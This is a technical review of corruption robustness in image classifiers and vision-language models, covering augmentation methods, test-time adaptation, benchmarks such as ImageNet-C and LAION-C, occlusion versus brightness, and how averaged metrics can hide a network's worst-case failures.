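Patch Gaussian combines Cutout and Gaussian augmentation by adding Gaussian noise inside a random square and leaving the rest of the image clean. It becomes ordinary Gaussian augmentation when the square is very large, and approaches Cutout when the noise is strong enough to destroy almost everything inside the square. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian lowered mean corruption error by 20% and raised clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6%. Gaussian augmentation lowered the error by 11% but reduced clean accuracy to 94.1%.

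The table gives ResNet-50's errors on ImageNet-C, again with AlexNet's error on each corruption set to 100. Lower is better.

| Training | Shot noise | JPEG | Contrast | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2 | 74.7 | 74.8 | 58.9 | 58.2 |
| Cutout | 72.7 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 59.9 | 58.6 |
| Gaussian augmentation | 68.1 | 76.3 | 75.4 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Patch Gaussian | 63.3 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 56.6 | 59.2 |

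Patch Gaussian avoided the harm to performance on images with contrast changes or fog, but it did not help with brightness. Noise in a single square also avoided this harm for Zhang and colleagues' transformer. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues did not test any of these networks on covered images, so their experiments don't show whether adding noise to the squares still protects against occlusion, as covering them can.

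### Similarity between training and test

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how closely training alterations resemble test corruptions. They described each alteration by how it shifts the features in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network, averaged over 100 images. If f(a) is the shift from a training alteration a and f(c) is the average shift from a corruption c, the distance between the training method and the corruption is

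d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

The minimum runs over 100,000 random samples of the training alterations, so d is small if even one of them resembles the corruption.

Researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic operations, five geometric and four involving colour. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error tended to be lower when the distance between the training operations and the corruption was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6. No training method included motion blur, for example, but those that overlaid shifted copies of a picture did well on it because the result looks blurred. Changing the colours did not help with motion blur.

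Mintun and colleagues used the minimum because networks can learn from rare examples. When they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise. A developer can therefore cover many corruptions without training heavily on any of them.

The measure predicted brightness errors poorly. Mintun and colleagues suggest that overall brightness varies so much from picture to picture that their features don't represent it well. Their evidence that similarity matters is therefore much stronger for noise and blur than for brightness.

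If similarity matters this much, a method could do well on ImageNet-C only because its training images resemble the benchmark. To test this, the researchers created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that the corruptions were about equally hard for an ordinary network. One of the ten is a checkerboard that hides parts of the image. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50.

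| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Checkerboard only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | 49.4% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 43.8% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 46.1% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 48.5% |
| Learned noise | 48.8% | 53.9% | 56.9% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 49.8% |

Patch Gaussian lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new corruptions. AutoAugment, AugMix, and the combination of DeepAugment with AugMix use a much wider range of alterations, and each kept more than half of its gain on the new corruptions. Five other models that did not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so the new test was not simply harder. Varied training brings some general robustness, though the gain on ImageNet-C can be larger than the general improvement.

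The checkerboard results are the most relevant to occlusion. The combination with the lowest average error did no better on the checkerboard than ordinary training. AutoAugment did best, and Mintun and colleagues suggest this is because its rotations and shifts leave empty areas in the training images. The other methods don't always fail, though, since AugMix lowered the checkerboard error on CIFAR-10 from 23.3% to 13.4%.

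The learned-noise network, which Rusak and colleagues trained on noise generated by a second network, had an error on the checkerboard 7.5 points higher than the ordinary network's. This suggests that noise training might sometimes make a classifier more vulnerable to covers. The evidence is weak, because this network also had different training settings and the checkerboard is only one kind of cover.

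### Side effects in ordinary photographs

Training alterations can also change which unaltered photographs a network gets wrong. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with three typical images of its class. The annotators marked which of sixteen factors made the image different, such as pose, darker lighting or an object in the way. The researchers then identified one main factor for each image and calculated an error ratio:

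error ratio = error rate on images with the factor ÷ error rate on all images

In one study, researchers trained several copies of ResNet-50 at each of several strengths of random cropping, colour jitter and blur. Stronger colour jitter reduced the error ratios for colour and brightness but raised the one for pose. Random cropping improved results for pose and partly visible objects but worsened them for unusual subcategories, such as a less typical breed. Blur improved results for texture but worsened them for pose.

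These side effects may be smaller than they sound. Because each image has only one main factor, the error ratios, weighted by how common each factor is, must average about 1. When the ratio for colour falls, some other ratio has to rise, even if the network makes no more mistakes on those images than before. Pose is the most common main factor, so its ratio is likely to rise. The experiment shows that colour jitter changes the mix of errors, but a higher ratio for pose doesn't prove that the network became worse at recognising unusual poses.

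Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also compared 209 existing models. Most did worse than their average when another object blocked the view, but comparatively well on brighter and darker pictures. Models trained with methods such as CutMix and AutoAugment did not do significantly better on individual factors than their overall accuracy would predict. Larger training sets raised accuracy across the factors. The estimates for occlusion and lighting are rough, because a blocking object was the main factor in only 80 images, darker lighting in 123 and brighter lighting in 45.

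### Newer training methods

More recent training recipes combine many image alterations with much longer training. Yang and colleagues compared an older recipe for ResNet-50 with one that trains for 600 passes through the data instead of 90 and adds random image operations, Mixup, CutMix and Random Erasing. Mean corruption error fell from 76.7 to 66.5 on ImageNet-C and from 79.4 to 66.1 on the dissimilar corruptions that Mintun and colleagues created. The gain was at least as large on the dissimilar set, which is encouraging for varied training, but some of the gain comes from generally better classification, since clean accuracy also rose from 75.7% to 80.7%.

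Yang and colleagues then added their own method, Suppress and Diversify. Early in training, the program compares the first layer's features on clean images and on copies with altered contrast and added noise. It keeps the filters whose features change least, replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it kept, and stops adjusting that layer. The table shows the effect on networks that already used the newer recipe, with AlexNet's error set to 100.

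| Corruption | ResNet-50 | With the method | ConvNeXt | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Pixelation | 80.7 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Contrast | 46.3 | 45.9 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 44.3 |
| Brightness | 46.4 | 50.2 | 39.4 | 38.4 |

ResNet-50's mean corruption error fell from 66.5 to 61.5, but the network became worse on brightness and fog. Part of that harm reflects a fall in clean accuracy from 80.7% to 79.5%. ConvNeXt improved on brightness and fog but became slightly worse on pixelation, so a developer can't assume that a method will have the same side effects on a different classifier.

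### Adapting at test time

Researchers call it test-time adaptation when a system adjusts its classifier to the images it receives, as three methods did on Baek and colleagues' photographs. The simplest version, BN-Adapt, replaces the fixed averages in batch normalisation with averages from the current batch of test images. A method called TENT does the same and also adjusts the scale and offset that each normalisation layer applies to its features. It chooses adjustments that make the predictions more confident, by reducing their entropy:

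H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the predicted probability of each. With two classes, H is 0.69 when each has a probability of 50% and 0.33 when one has a probability of 90%. TENT needs no labels, but it can make a wrong prediction more confident.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested test-time adaptation methods on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 points and BN-Adapt by 12.2, but TENT's gain was 28 points on noise, 15 on blur, and 5 on the weather group, which includes brightness and fog. On impulse noise at the highest severity, TENT raised accuracy from 27% to 67%.

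Both methods lowered accuracy on the three mildest levels of brightening and on the mildest levels of fog and contrast. The largest loss on brightness was 1.1 points, with TENT. The ordinary network was already at least 90% accurate on these images, so adaptation had little to correct, and averages from a batch of 200 images are less precise than averages from the whole training set.

Every image in a batch had the same corruption at the same severity, which probably made adaptation easier than it was on Baek and colleagues' photographs.

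Adaptation can produce the opposite pattern in models that match images with text. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a method that adjusts CLIP's representation of each class as test images arrive. On ImageNet-C, it raised CLIP's accuracy on brightened images from 55.0% to 56.6%, but slightly lowered accuracy on Gaussian noise (from 13.0% to 12.9%) and contrast (from 17.6% to 17.3%). Average accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. An older adaptation method in the same comparison raised accuracy on pixelated images by almost six points but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%.

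Neither benchmark includes occlusion. Updating averages is unlikely to help much with it, because covers vary in shape, texture and position and so do not shift a feature in the same way in every image.

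## Do large models trained on web images still have these weaknesses?

Models trained on very large, loosely filtered collections of internet images have overcome much of their weakness to brightness changes made with software, but they still lose a lot of accuracy when something blocks the view. OpenCLIP-h's large losses on Baek and colleagues' photographs suggest that pictures taken in bad light are still harder for these models than pictures darkened afterwards.

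### The exposure explanation

Many web-trained models score well on ImageNet-C. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that these scores may reflect exposure to the corruptions rather than general robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich designed ImageNet-C for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Web collections already contain noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures, so web-trained models have been trained on images similar to those in the test. Mintun and colleagues had found a similar effect on a smaller scale, where altering training images helped most against corruptions that resembled the alterations.

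A search of LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up pictures with similar damage. The same study introduced LAION-C, a benchmark built from distortions that should be rare online. Many models had similar scores on ImageNet-C, but their scores on LAION-C varied widely.

Finally, they measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION with the Fréchet inception distance. This describes each set of images by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features, here taken from a CLIP model, and computes

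‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and 70 for LAION-C.

This evidence does not measure how much exposure to damaged pictures helped any particular model. The search shows that such pictures exist in LAION, but not how common they are. LAION-C is harder partly by design, because the researchers chose its strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing. The distance between image sets can also increase with the severity of the damage, not just its unfamiliarity. A direct test would train the same network twice, once on the full collection and once with the noisy pictures removed.

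Web training also doesn't guarantee resistance to noise. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) compares nearly identical vision transformers with different trained weights and finds that those with CLIP's weights tend to rank worse under Gaussian noise. The main cause was the mean and standard deviation used to rescale pixel values before they reach the network. Changing these constants made CLIP more robust. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian and shot noise were the only corruptions of the 19 tested that consistently lowered accuracy across networks, although noisy pictures are common online.

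The choice of web images seems to matter more than their number. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training data. The differences between the models' results on ImageNet-C grew as severity rose. The model trained on several high-quality collections had an error rate below 30% even at severity level 5, while training on a very large collection without quality control brought little benefit.

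ImageNet-C scores still give some indication of how well models handle unfamiliar distortions. Across 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation with LAION-C was 0.66 (Kendall's τ). Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks ranked about 83% of model pairs in the same order. Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected input. Exposure to ImageNet-C's distortions during training is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of general robustness, but it probably doesn't explain all of the progress.

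### LAION-C's six distortions

LAION-C contains 273 ImageNet pictures for each of 16 broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair. It applies six distortions at five levels, which gives about 131,000 images:

- **Mosaic** divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with another picture of similar average colour.
- **Glitched** moves parts of the picture sideways, misaligns the colour channels and adds horizontal lines.
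- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short line segments.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** pastes 100 to 1,200 small patches from other pictures at random positions.
- **Luminance checkerboard** divides the picture into 14 by 14 squares and makes them alternately lighter and darker.

Photo mosaics and glitch art exist online too, so these distortions are probably rare in web collections but not absent from them.

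The researchers tested 58 vision models, from older networks such as ResNet-50 to large web-trained transformers, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 students each classified 600 distorted pictures, viewing each one for 2.5 seconds and then choosing a category within two seconds. Each student saw only two distortions, so the best human score for a distortion is the best of about six people.

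### Covers and uneven light

The shapes and stickers test occlusion, and the checkerboard tests uneven lighting. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five levels. Guessing would give about 6%.

| Classifier | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.4% | 21.2% | 7.0% |
| BEiT-v2-L | 70.2% | 11.8% | 43.8% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL, trained on LAION | 77.4% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
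| ViT-H, trained on LAION | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% |
| ViT-L, from OpenAI's CLIP | 98.6% | 55.4% | 22.4% |
| EVA-G | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 54.2% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| Best person | 63.4% | 40.4% | 35.7% |
| Average person | 53.1% | 34.3% | 29.1% |

EVA-G, which had the highest overall score, made errors on fewer than 3% of the checkerboard pictures, but on 19% of those with shapes and 47% of those with stickers. The checkerboard is a demanding lighting test because neighbouring squares change in opposite directions, so subtracting one average from the whole picture can't undo it. At the strongest setting, the change is at least 150 grey levels. If the software adds or subtracts this amount and clips the result, a lightened square keeps detail only where the original values were below about 105, and a darkened one only where they were above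 150.

The severities of the distortions are not matched, so the scores don't show that occlusion is generally harder than uneven light. Even at the mildest level, shapes cover 62% of the object on average and stickers cover 66%. At the strongest level, both cover more than 90%. People also found the shapes and stickers harder than the checkerboard, and the best models beat the best people on all three distortions. Some of the remaining errors must therefore come from missing evidence.

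A comparison between models gives better evidence that the two problems are separate. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L scored 28 points higher than BEiT-v2-L on the checkerboard but only about half BEiT-v2-L's score on stickers. BEiT-v2-L did well on stickers but little better than guessing on shapes, so a model that can handle one kind of cover can't necessarily handle another. Li, Klein and colleagues suggest that models may learn to handle covers from masked image modelling, in which a network predicts hidden parts of its training images. This would fit BEiT-v2-L's result on stickers but not on shapes.

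A model can classify partly covered pictures accurately without recognising the object. The researchers think some models relied on the visible background, which may be enough to tell a boat from a chair. Such a model could fail when the object appears in an unusual place.

It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from web images. A base-size vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, the full collection that includes ImageNet's standard thousand categories, averaged 47.1% on LAION-C. Another base-size transformer, trained on LAION, averaged 36.4%. The first model divides images into smaller patches, which may have helped.

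### Training on the distortions

A fine-tuning experiment tested whether the distorted pictures still contained enough information to classify them. The researchers trained the ViT-H further on 336,000 ImageNet pictures with LAION-C's distortions. Averaged over the five levels, its accuracy changed as follows:

| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
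| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

In its breakdown by level, the paper lists a rise at level 3 after fine-tuning from 6.7% to 93.6% for shapes and from 95.1% to 98.8% for the checkerboard. The large difference between these gains depends on the 6.7%, which is doubtful. The five figures for shapes before fine-tuning average only 12%, but the paper twice gives the same network's average as 64.4%. The sticker figures before fine-tuning average 45%, not the stated 24.6%. The figures for the checkerboard match the stated averages, as do those for shapes after fine-tuning.

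The 93.6% is therefore the more useful number. At level 3, shapes cover about 85% of the object, yet the fine-tuned network was nearly always right, so much of the original network's difficulty with shapes came from failing to use evidence that was still there. On the checkerboard, the original network had little to learn except at level 5, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 56.6% to 92.5%. On stickers at level 5, the fine-tuned network reached only 14.3%, which suggests almost no usable evidence remained.

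Evidently, good accuracy under uneven light did not make the network able to recognize images partly covered by shapes, and it had to train on covered images to learn this. The experiment doesn't show whether training on covered images alone would have been enough, because the network trained on all six distortions together.

### Questions about damaged pictures

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and text and answer in text, show a similar difference between brightness and occlusion. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine openly available models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The main test used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, most of which require looking at the picture. Without it, accuracy fell by 46.7 points on average.

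Severe darkening lowered the models' accuracy by only 1.6 points on average, while mild glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. The darkening multiplies brightness by 0.1, so a pixel value of 200 becomes 20. This leaves about 26 grey levels, in their original order, and adds none of the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. A model that can adjust for the lower brightness therefore loses little accuracy.

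The paper reports that darkening lowered the Qwen models' accuracy by 4.0 points. This can't be right, because darkening turned a correct answer into a wrong one on only about 3.1% of questions for these models. Across all nine models, it did so on 4.2% of questions on average, so average accuracy can't have fallen by more than 4.2 points, even if the figure of 1.6 points for the average loss is too low.

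Noise hurt some model families more than others. The strongest shot noise lowered scores by an average of 5.1 points for Qwen models, 5.6 for Molmo2, 12.4 for InternVL3.5 and 12.9 for Gemma 3. The average drop across the nine models was about 8.5 points. JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered scores by 0.3 points for Qwen and 0.6 for InternVL3.5, but this compression is fairly light compared with ImageNet-C, where the quality setting goes down to 7.

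The benchmark has three occlusion masks, which cover random areas, a grid of cells or the centre of the picture. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini list the five most harmful corruptions for each model at each strength, so their results give exact losses for a mask only when it appears on a list:

- The strongest centre mask cost Molmo2-4B 9.0 points, Qwen3-VL-4B about 6 and Qwen3-VL-30B 5.7. For each of these models, that is more than twice the largest loss that darkening could have caused.
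- The strongest random and grid masks appear on none of the MMBench lists. Their cost was therefore at most 5.7 to 12.7 points, depending on the model.
- The mildest grid mask cost between 1.1 and 2.8 points for the five models on whose lists it appears. The mildest random mask cost two Qwen models 1.2 points each.

A centre mask often hides the subject of the question, so some of this loss may be unavoidable. Enlarging a picture by a factor of six lowered scores by between 26 and 34 points, far more than any mask did, so occlusion was not the models' worst weakness by these figures.

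Although the models tolerate brightness changes, inverting the colours, as in a photographic negative, caused a 10.1-point drop. This may be because dim pictures are common online and negatives are rare, so the models saw more dim pictures in training. A simpler possible explanation is that darkening an image keeps its lighter areas lighter than their surroundings, while inversion makes them darker.

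Glass blur lowered the Qwen models' scores by 7.0 points at the mildest setting but only 4.1 at the strongest. This odd pattern makes the main comparison less informative.

### Something on the glass

The clearest evidence that occlusion is still a weakness of recent models comes from video. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models on multiple-choice questions about clean videos and damaged copies of them. Obstructed glass in front of the camera caused the largest drop in accuracy for every model, with the average falling from 80.8% to 60.6%.

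The benchmark simulates this obstruction by combining soft-edged translucent masks, local blur and a tint. It uses the same settings for every video with this corruption. The table shows how many percentage points five models lost and the average loss across all 23.

| Model | Obstructed glass | Defocus | Underexposure | Overexposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B | 20.3 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 5.7 |
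| Qwen3.5, 27B | 16.4 | 10.8 | 7.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 16.4 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125B | 19.8 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 38B | 20.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of 23 models | 20.1 | 14.1 | 9.6 | 5.7 |

(B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.)

Larger or newer models did not reliably reduce the loss. Qwen3.5 improved somewhat between its smallest and largest versions, but the newer Qwen3.8 of the same size did no better on obstructed glass, and the 125B model did worse. Brightness also remained a problem. Underexposure lowered scores by almost ten points, far more than darkening did in VLM-RobustBench, though the benchmarks use different questions, models and formulas.

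This corruption blurs the picture as well as covering part of it, so the 20-point loss does not come from occlusion alone. Defocus without any cover caused a 14.1-point loss, and He and colleagues did not test the masks without the blur. The loss also depends on the fixed settings, since a lighter smear on the glass would presumably do less harm. Still, all 23 models lost at least 15.3 points, so the result does not depend on a few weak ones.

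Obstruction lowered accuracy most on questions about a basic object or event, where it fell by 27.1 points, compared with 14.0 points on questions that required combining several observations. Models already did worse on these harder questions, so they had less accuracy to lose. Even so, a model's ability to reason about a scene evidently does not make up for failing to recognize what is in it.

### Proprietary models

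He and colleagues also tested six proprietary models, but only on real driving footage in rain, snow, fog or darkness. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 86.5% of the questions about night driving correctly, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 84.7%. The best open model, Kimi K3, scored 83.9%. These are good scores for dark scenes, but there is no daylight version of the same footage, so it is unknown how much darkness lowered them. The tests on this footage did not cover obstructed glass.

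*Losing the Plot* (Shin, Sampson and colleagues, 2025) tested three slightly older proprietary models on both brightness changes and occlusion. For each of 100 charts, a multiple-choice question required the model to pick the false statement about the chart. The brightness, contrast, noise and JPEG changes correspond to level 4 of ImageNet-C. The occlusion hides at most about 7% of the chart.

| Charts | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
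|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 70% | 76% | 88% |
| Brightness | 63% | 70% | 81% |
| Contrast | 63% | 57% | 57% |
| Gaussian noise | 59% | 68% | 67% |
| JPEG | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| Important details covered | 60% | 65% | 76% |
| Random block covered | 67% | 68% | 87% |

Covering labels and other important details lowered each model's score by 10 to 12 points, while changing the brightness lowered it by 6 or 7. With only 100 questions, the difference is uncertain for any one model, but covering details had the larger effect in all three. Covering a random block of similar size usually did less harm.

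The progress on brightness does not extend to low-contrast charts. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 31 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 19, more than either lost with any of the covers. Charts depend on thin lines, small text and colour differences that a strong contrast reduction can erase, whereas a large object in a photograph may remain recognisable.

The models' responses sometimes included a request for a clearer image when a chart was blurred. When part of a chart was covered, the responses often gave a confident answer based on the visible part, without mentioning that the rest was hidden.

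## What should a claim of robustness say, and how should it be tested?

A claim of robustness should specify the corruption and its range, the test images, the measure of performance, the pass mark and the conditions of use. Many claims rely on a single average or on tests with one corruption family, and either can hide a serious weakness. A developer should test at least one corruption from every family the system is likely to encounter, and report the worst results along with the average.

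### Equal averages, different networks

When Laugros and colleagues averaged robustness scores over their ten corruptions, adversarial training made almost no difference to the average. The ordinary network and three of the four adversarially trained ones scored 0.85, and the fourth scored 0.84.

Training with projected gradient descent raised four of the ten individual scores by a total of 0.38 and lowered the other six by a total of 0.34. It helped with noise, blur and the striped artefacts that electrical interference causes, but it made the network worse at handling translation (moving the picture sideways or up and down) and changes in contrast and brightness. A network trained this way would suit a camera with a grainy sensor in steady light better than the ordinary one, but it would be a worse choice for a camera outdoors in changing light.

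### Why mean corruption error can reverse a ranking

Two averages of the same results can also disagree about which network is better. Mean corruption error (mCE) compares a network f with a baseline network f₀:

mCE = (1/K) × Σₖ [ Σₛ Eₖₛ(f) ÷ Σₛ Eₖₛ(f₀) ]

Eₖₛ is the error rate under corruption k at severity s, and K is the number of corruptions. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, so the baseline scores 100 and lower is better.

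Yin and colleagues used their ordinary CIFAR-10 network as the baseline. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their accuracies on each of the fifteen corruptions.

| | Ordinary | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 96% | 94% | 87% | 97% |
| Average accuracy on corrupted images | 77% | 83% | 81% | 86% |
| mCE | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |
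| Relative corruption error | 100 | 85 | 44 | 58 |
| Accuracy on the worst corruption | 54% | 57% | 69% | 71% |

The adversarially trained network has higher average accuracy than the ordinary one but a worse mCE, because mCE divides each error rate by the baseline's. On glass blur, adversarial training cut the error rate from 43.2% to 19.8%, a ratio of 0.46. On brightened images, it raised the error rate from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.55. The gain on glass blur is three times as large in percentage points, but the loss on brightness moves the mCE almost three times as far. The ratio can fall only from 1 to 0, but it can rise far above 1 when the baseline makes few errors.

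Fog has the same effect, with a ratio of 2.73. Over the other thirteen corruptions, the adversarially trained network's mCE would be 84, so two of the fifteen corruptions turn a clear improvement into a worse overall result.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the adversarially trained network were the baseline, the ordinary network's mCE would be about 120, so whichever network is the baseline looks better.

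Relative corruption error uses the rise in error from clean to corrupted images in place of the error itself. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, give it as a companion to mCE. For each corruption it is

Σₛ (Eₖₛ(f) − E_clean(f)) ÷ Σₛ (Eₖₛ(f₀) − E_clean(f₀))

averaged over the corruptions. By this measure the adversarially trained network is the best of the four, with a score of 44. Brightening costs it only 0.2 points of accuracy, and its high error rate on brightened images is nearly all error that it also makes on clean ones. mCE counts those errors against it and relative corruption error ignores them.

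Relative corruption error is a valid measure of how much harm a corruption does, but it favours networks that had little accuracy to lose. It therefore ranks adversarial training above AutoAugment, even though AutoAugment classified more of the corrupted images correctly. Someone choosing a classifier to install needs to know each candidate's accuracy on clean images and under each corruption.

### The list of corruptions sets the weights

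An average over a set of corruptions depends on which corruptions are in the set. In ImageNet-C's average, the three noises have a fifth of the weight, the four blurs have slightly more than a quarter, and brightness has a fifteenth. Occlusion isn't included, so a network could fail on every partly covered picture without any effect on its score. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists the contents of eight benchmark datasets, and none includes an object in front of the subject. The closest entries are spatter and Mintun and colleagues' checkerboard.

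The scores from Laugros and colleagues show how much the list can matter. The table gives the average for three possible lists, assuming that every kind of noise would score the same as Gaussian noise and every blur the same as defocus blur.

| Corruptions on the list | Ordinary | Trained with projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Three noises, four blurs, brightness, contrast | 0.82 | 0.91 |
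| One noise, one blur, brightness, contrast, occlusion | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Brightness, contrast, colour, translation | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The first list resembles ImageNet-C in its balance of noise and blur, and adversarial training looks very effective on it. On the second list most of the advantage disappears, and on the third the ordinary network performs better. A researcher who adds every noise and blur that comes to mind will produce a list like the first by accident.

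Laugros and colleagues chose their own list by three criteria. It should cover the corruptions common in real applications, each corruption should do noticeable harm, and no two should overlap. They measured overlap by training a network on one corruption and testing it on another. One way to express the result as a number is the share of the possible protection that transfers from corruption a to corruption b:

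share = (R_b after training on a − R_b ordinary) ÷ (R_b after training on b − R_b ordinary)

R_b is the robustness score under b. The share for Gaussian and speckle noise is (0.98 − 0.87) ÷ (0.99 − 0.87), or about 0.92. It is 0.76 from zoom blur to defocus blur, but only about 0.12 from the nine other corruptions together to noise. A tester could treat corruptions with a high share in both directions as one family, then keep one of them or average within the family before averaging across families. Both methods count noise once, however many kinds of noise the tester includes.

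Tests should measure the shares at the severities that matter in use. Moderate noises protected against one another in this experiment, but Geirhos and colleagues found no such protection between much stronger ones. Protection can also be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was between fog and low contrast.

The second criterion, noticeable harm, can wrongly exclude a corruption if it is tested at too low a severity. Laugros and colleagues dropped JPEG compression under this criterion, and their small occluding squares nearly failed it too, although larger covers can do great damage. A tester should raise the severity to the highest level expected in use before deciding that a corruption is harmless.

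### Scores that expose the worst result

Weighting each condition by how often it occurs still produces an average, in which high accuracy in one condition can make up for low accuracy in another. If a classifier is 95% accurate in clear weather and always wrong in fog, and fog affects 1% of pictures, its overall accuracy is about 94%.

Non-compensatory scoring sets a separate minimum for each requirement, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. Testers can report the lowest score in any family, count the conditions in which the classifier fails severely, and reject any classifier that misses a minimum. *Beyond aggregate scores* (Florez-Zela, 2026) used all three methods on networks that decide whether a driver's eye is open or closed.

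The study trained six small networks on near-infrared pictures of eyes and tested them on 9,377 pictures of five people who were not in the training set. Software added Gaussian noise or motion blur, or multiplied the brightness by 0.5, 0.7 or 1.5. The study measured performance by macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its pictures that the network finds with the share of the pictures assigned to it that belong there. A perfect classifier scores 1.

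| Network | Unaltered | Lowest under brightness changes | Mildest noise | Lowest under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The mildest noise had a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, half that of ImageNet-C's mildest Gaussian noise. It made MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 label every eye as closed. Brightness changes did little harm, except to EfficientFormer-L1. A developer who tested only brightness could have called five of these networks robust, though four of them fail under faint noise.

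The training probably explains much of the difference, because it included random changes in brightness and contrast but no noise. The study did not train the same networks with noise to check this. DeiT-Tiny had the same training but handled mild noise, so the network's design seems to matter too.

Ordinary accuracy would have hidden the collapse, because 8,028 of the test pictures show closed eyes and only 1,349 show open ones. A network that always predicts "closed" is right 86% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.46 because its F1 for open eyes is zero. The direction of the errors also matters. In a car, a network that labels every eye as closed would raise constant false alarms. EfficientFormer-L1 labelled every eye as open under moderate noise, so it would miss a driver whose eyes had closed.

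Averaging across families can also hide a severe weakness. MobileNetV3-Large averaged 0.98 for brightness, 0.93 for blur and 0.46 for noise. The mean of the three is 0.79, which suggests only a moderate weakness even though the network does very poorly on noisy pictures.

For the final decision, Florez-Zela used a second collection of 77,119 video frames of 11 people. Networks trained on this collection had to meet two main requirements:

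- The network had to find at least half of the frames in each class (open or blinking) under each of 21 corrupted conditions, and it could not collapse by giving 95% or more of its answers to one class.
- On a small onboard computer, it had to process a pair of eyes within 33.3 milliseconds at least 95% of the time, which is fast enough for 30 frames a second.

No network met both the speed requirement and the minimum for its worst condition. MobileNetV3-Large and ShuffleNetV2 were fast enough, but in its worst condition MobileNetV3-Large found only 18% of one class, and ShuffleNetV2 found 0%. DeiT-Tiny had the highest worst-case result, 31%, and took 52.7 milliseconds. ShuffleNetV2 collapsed in 10 of the 21 conditions, RepViT-M1.0 in 15 and EfficientFormer-L1 in 5. The other three networks never collapsed but still missed the minimum, so counting collapses would not have been enough without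 the minimum.

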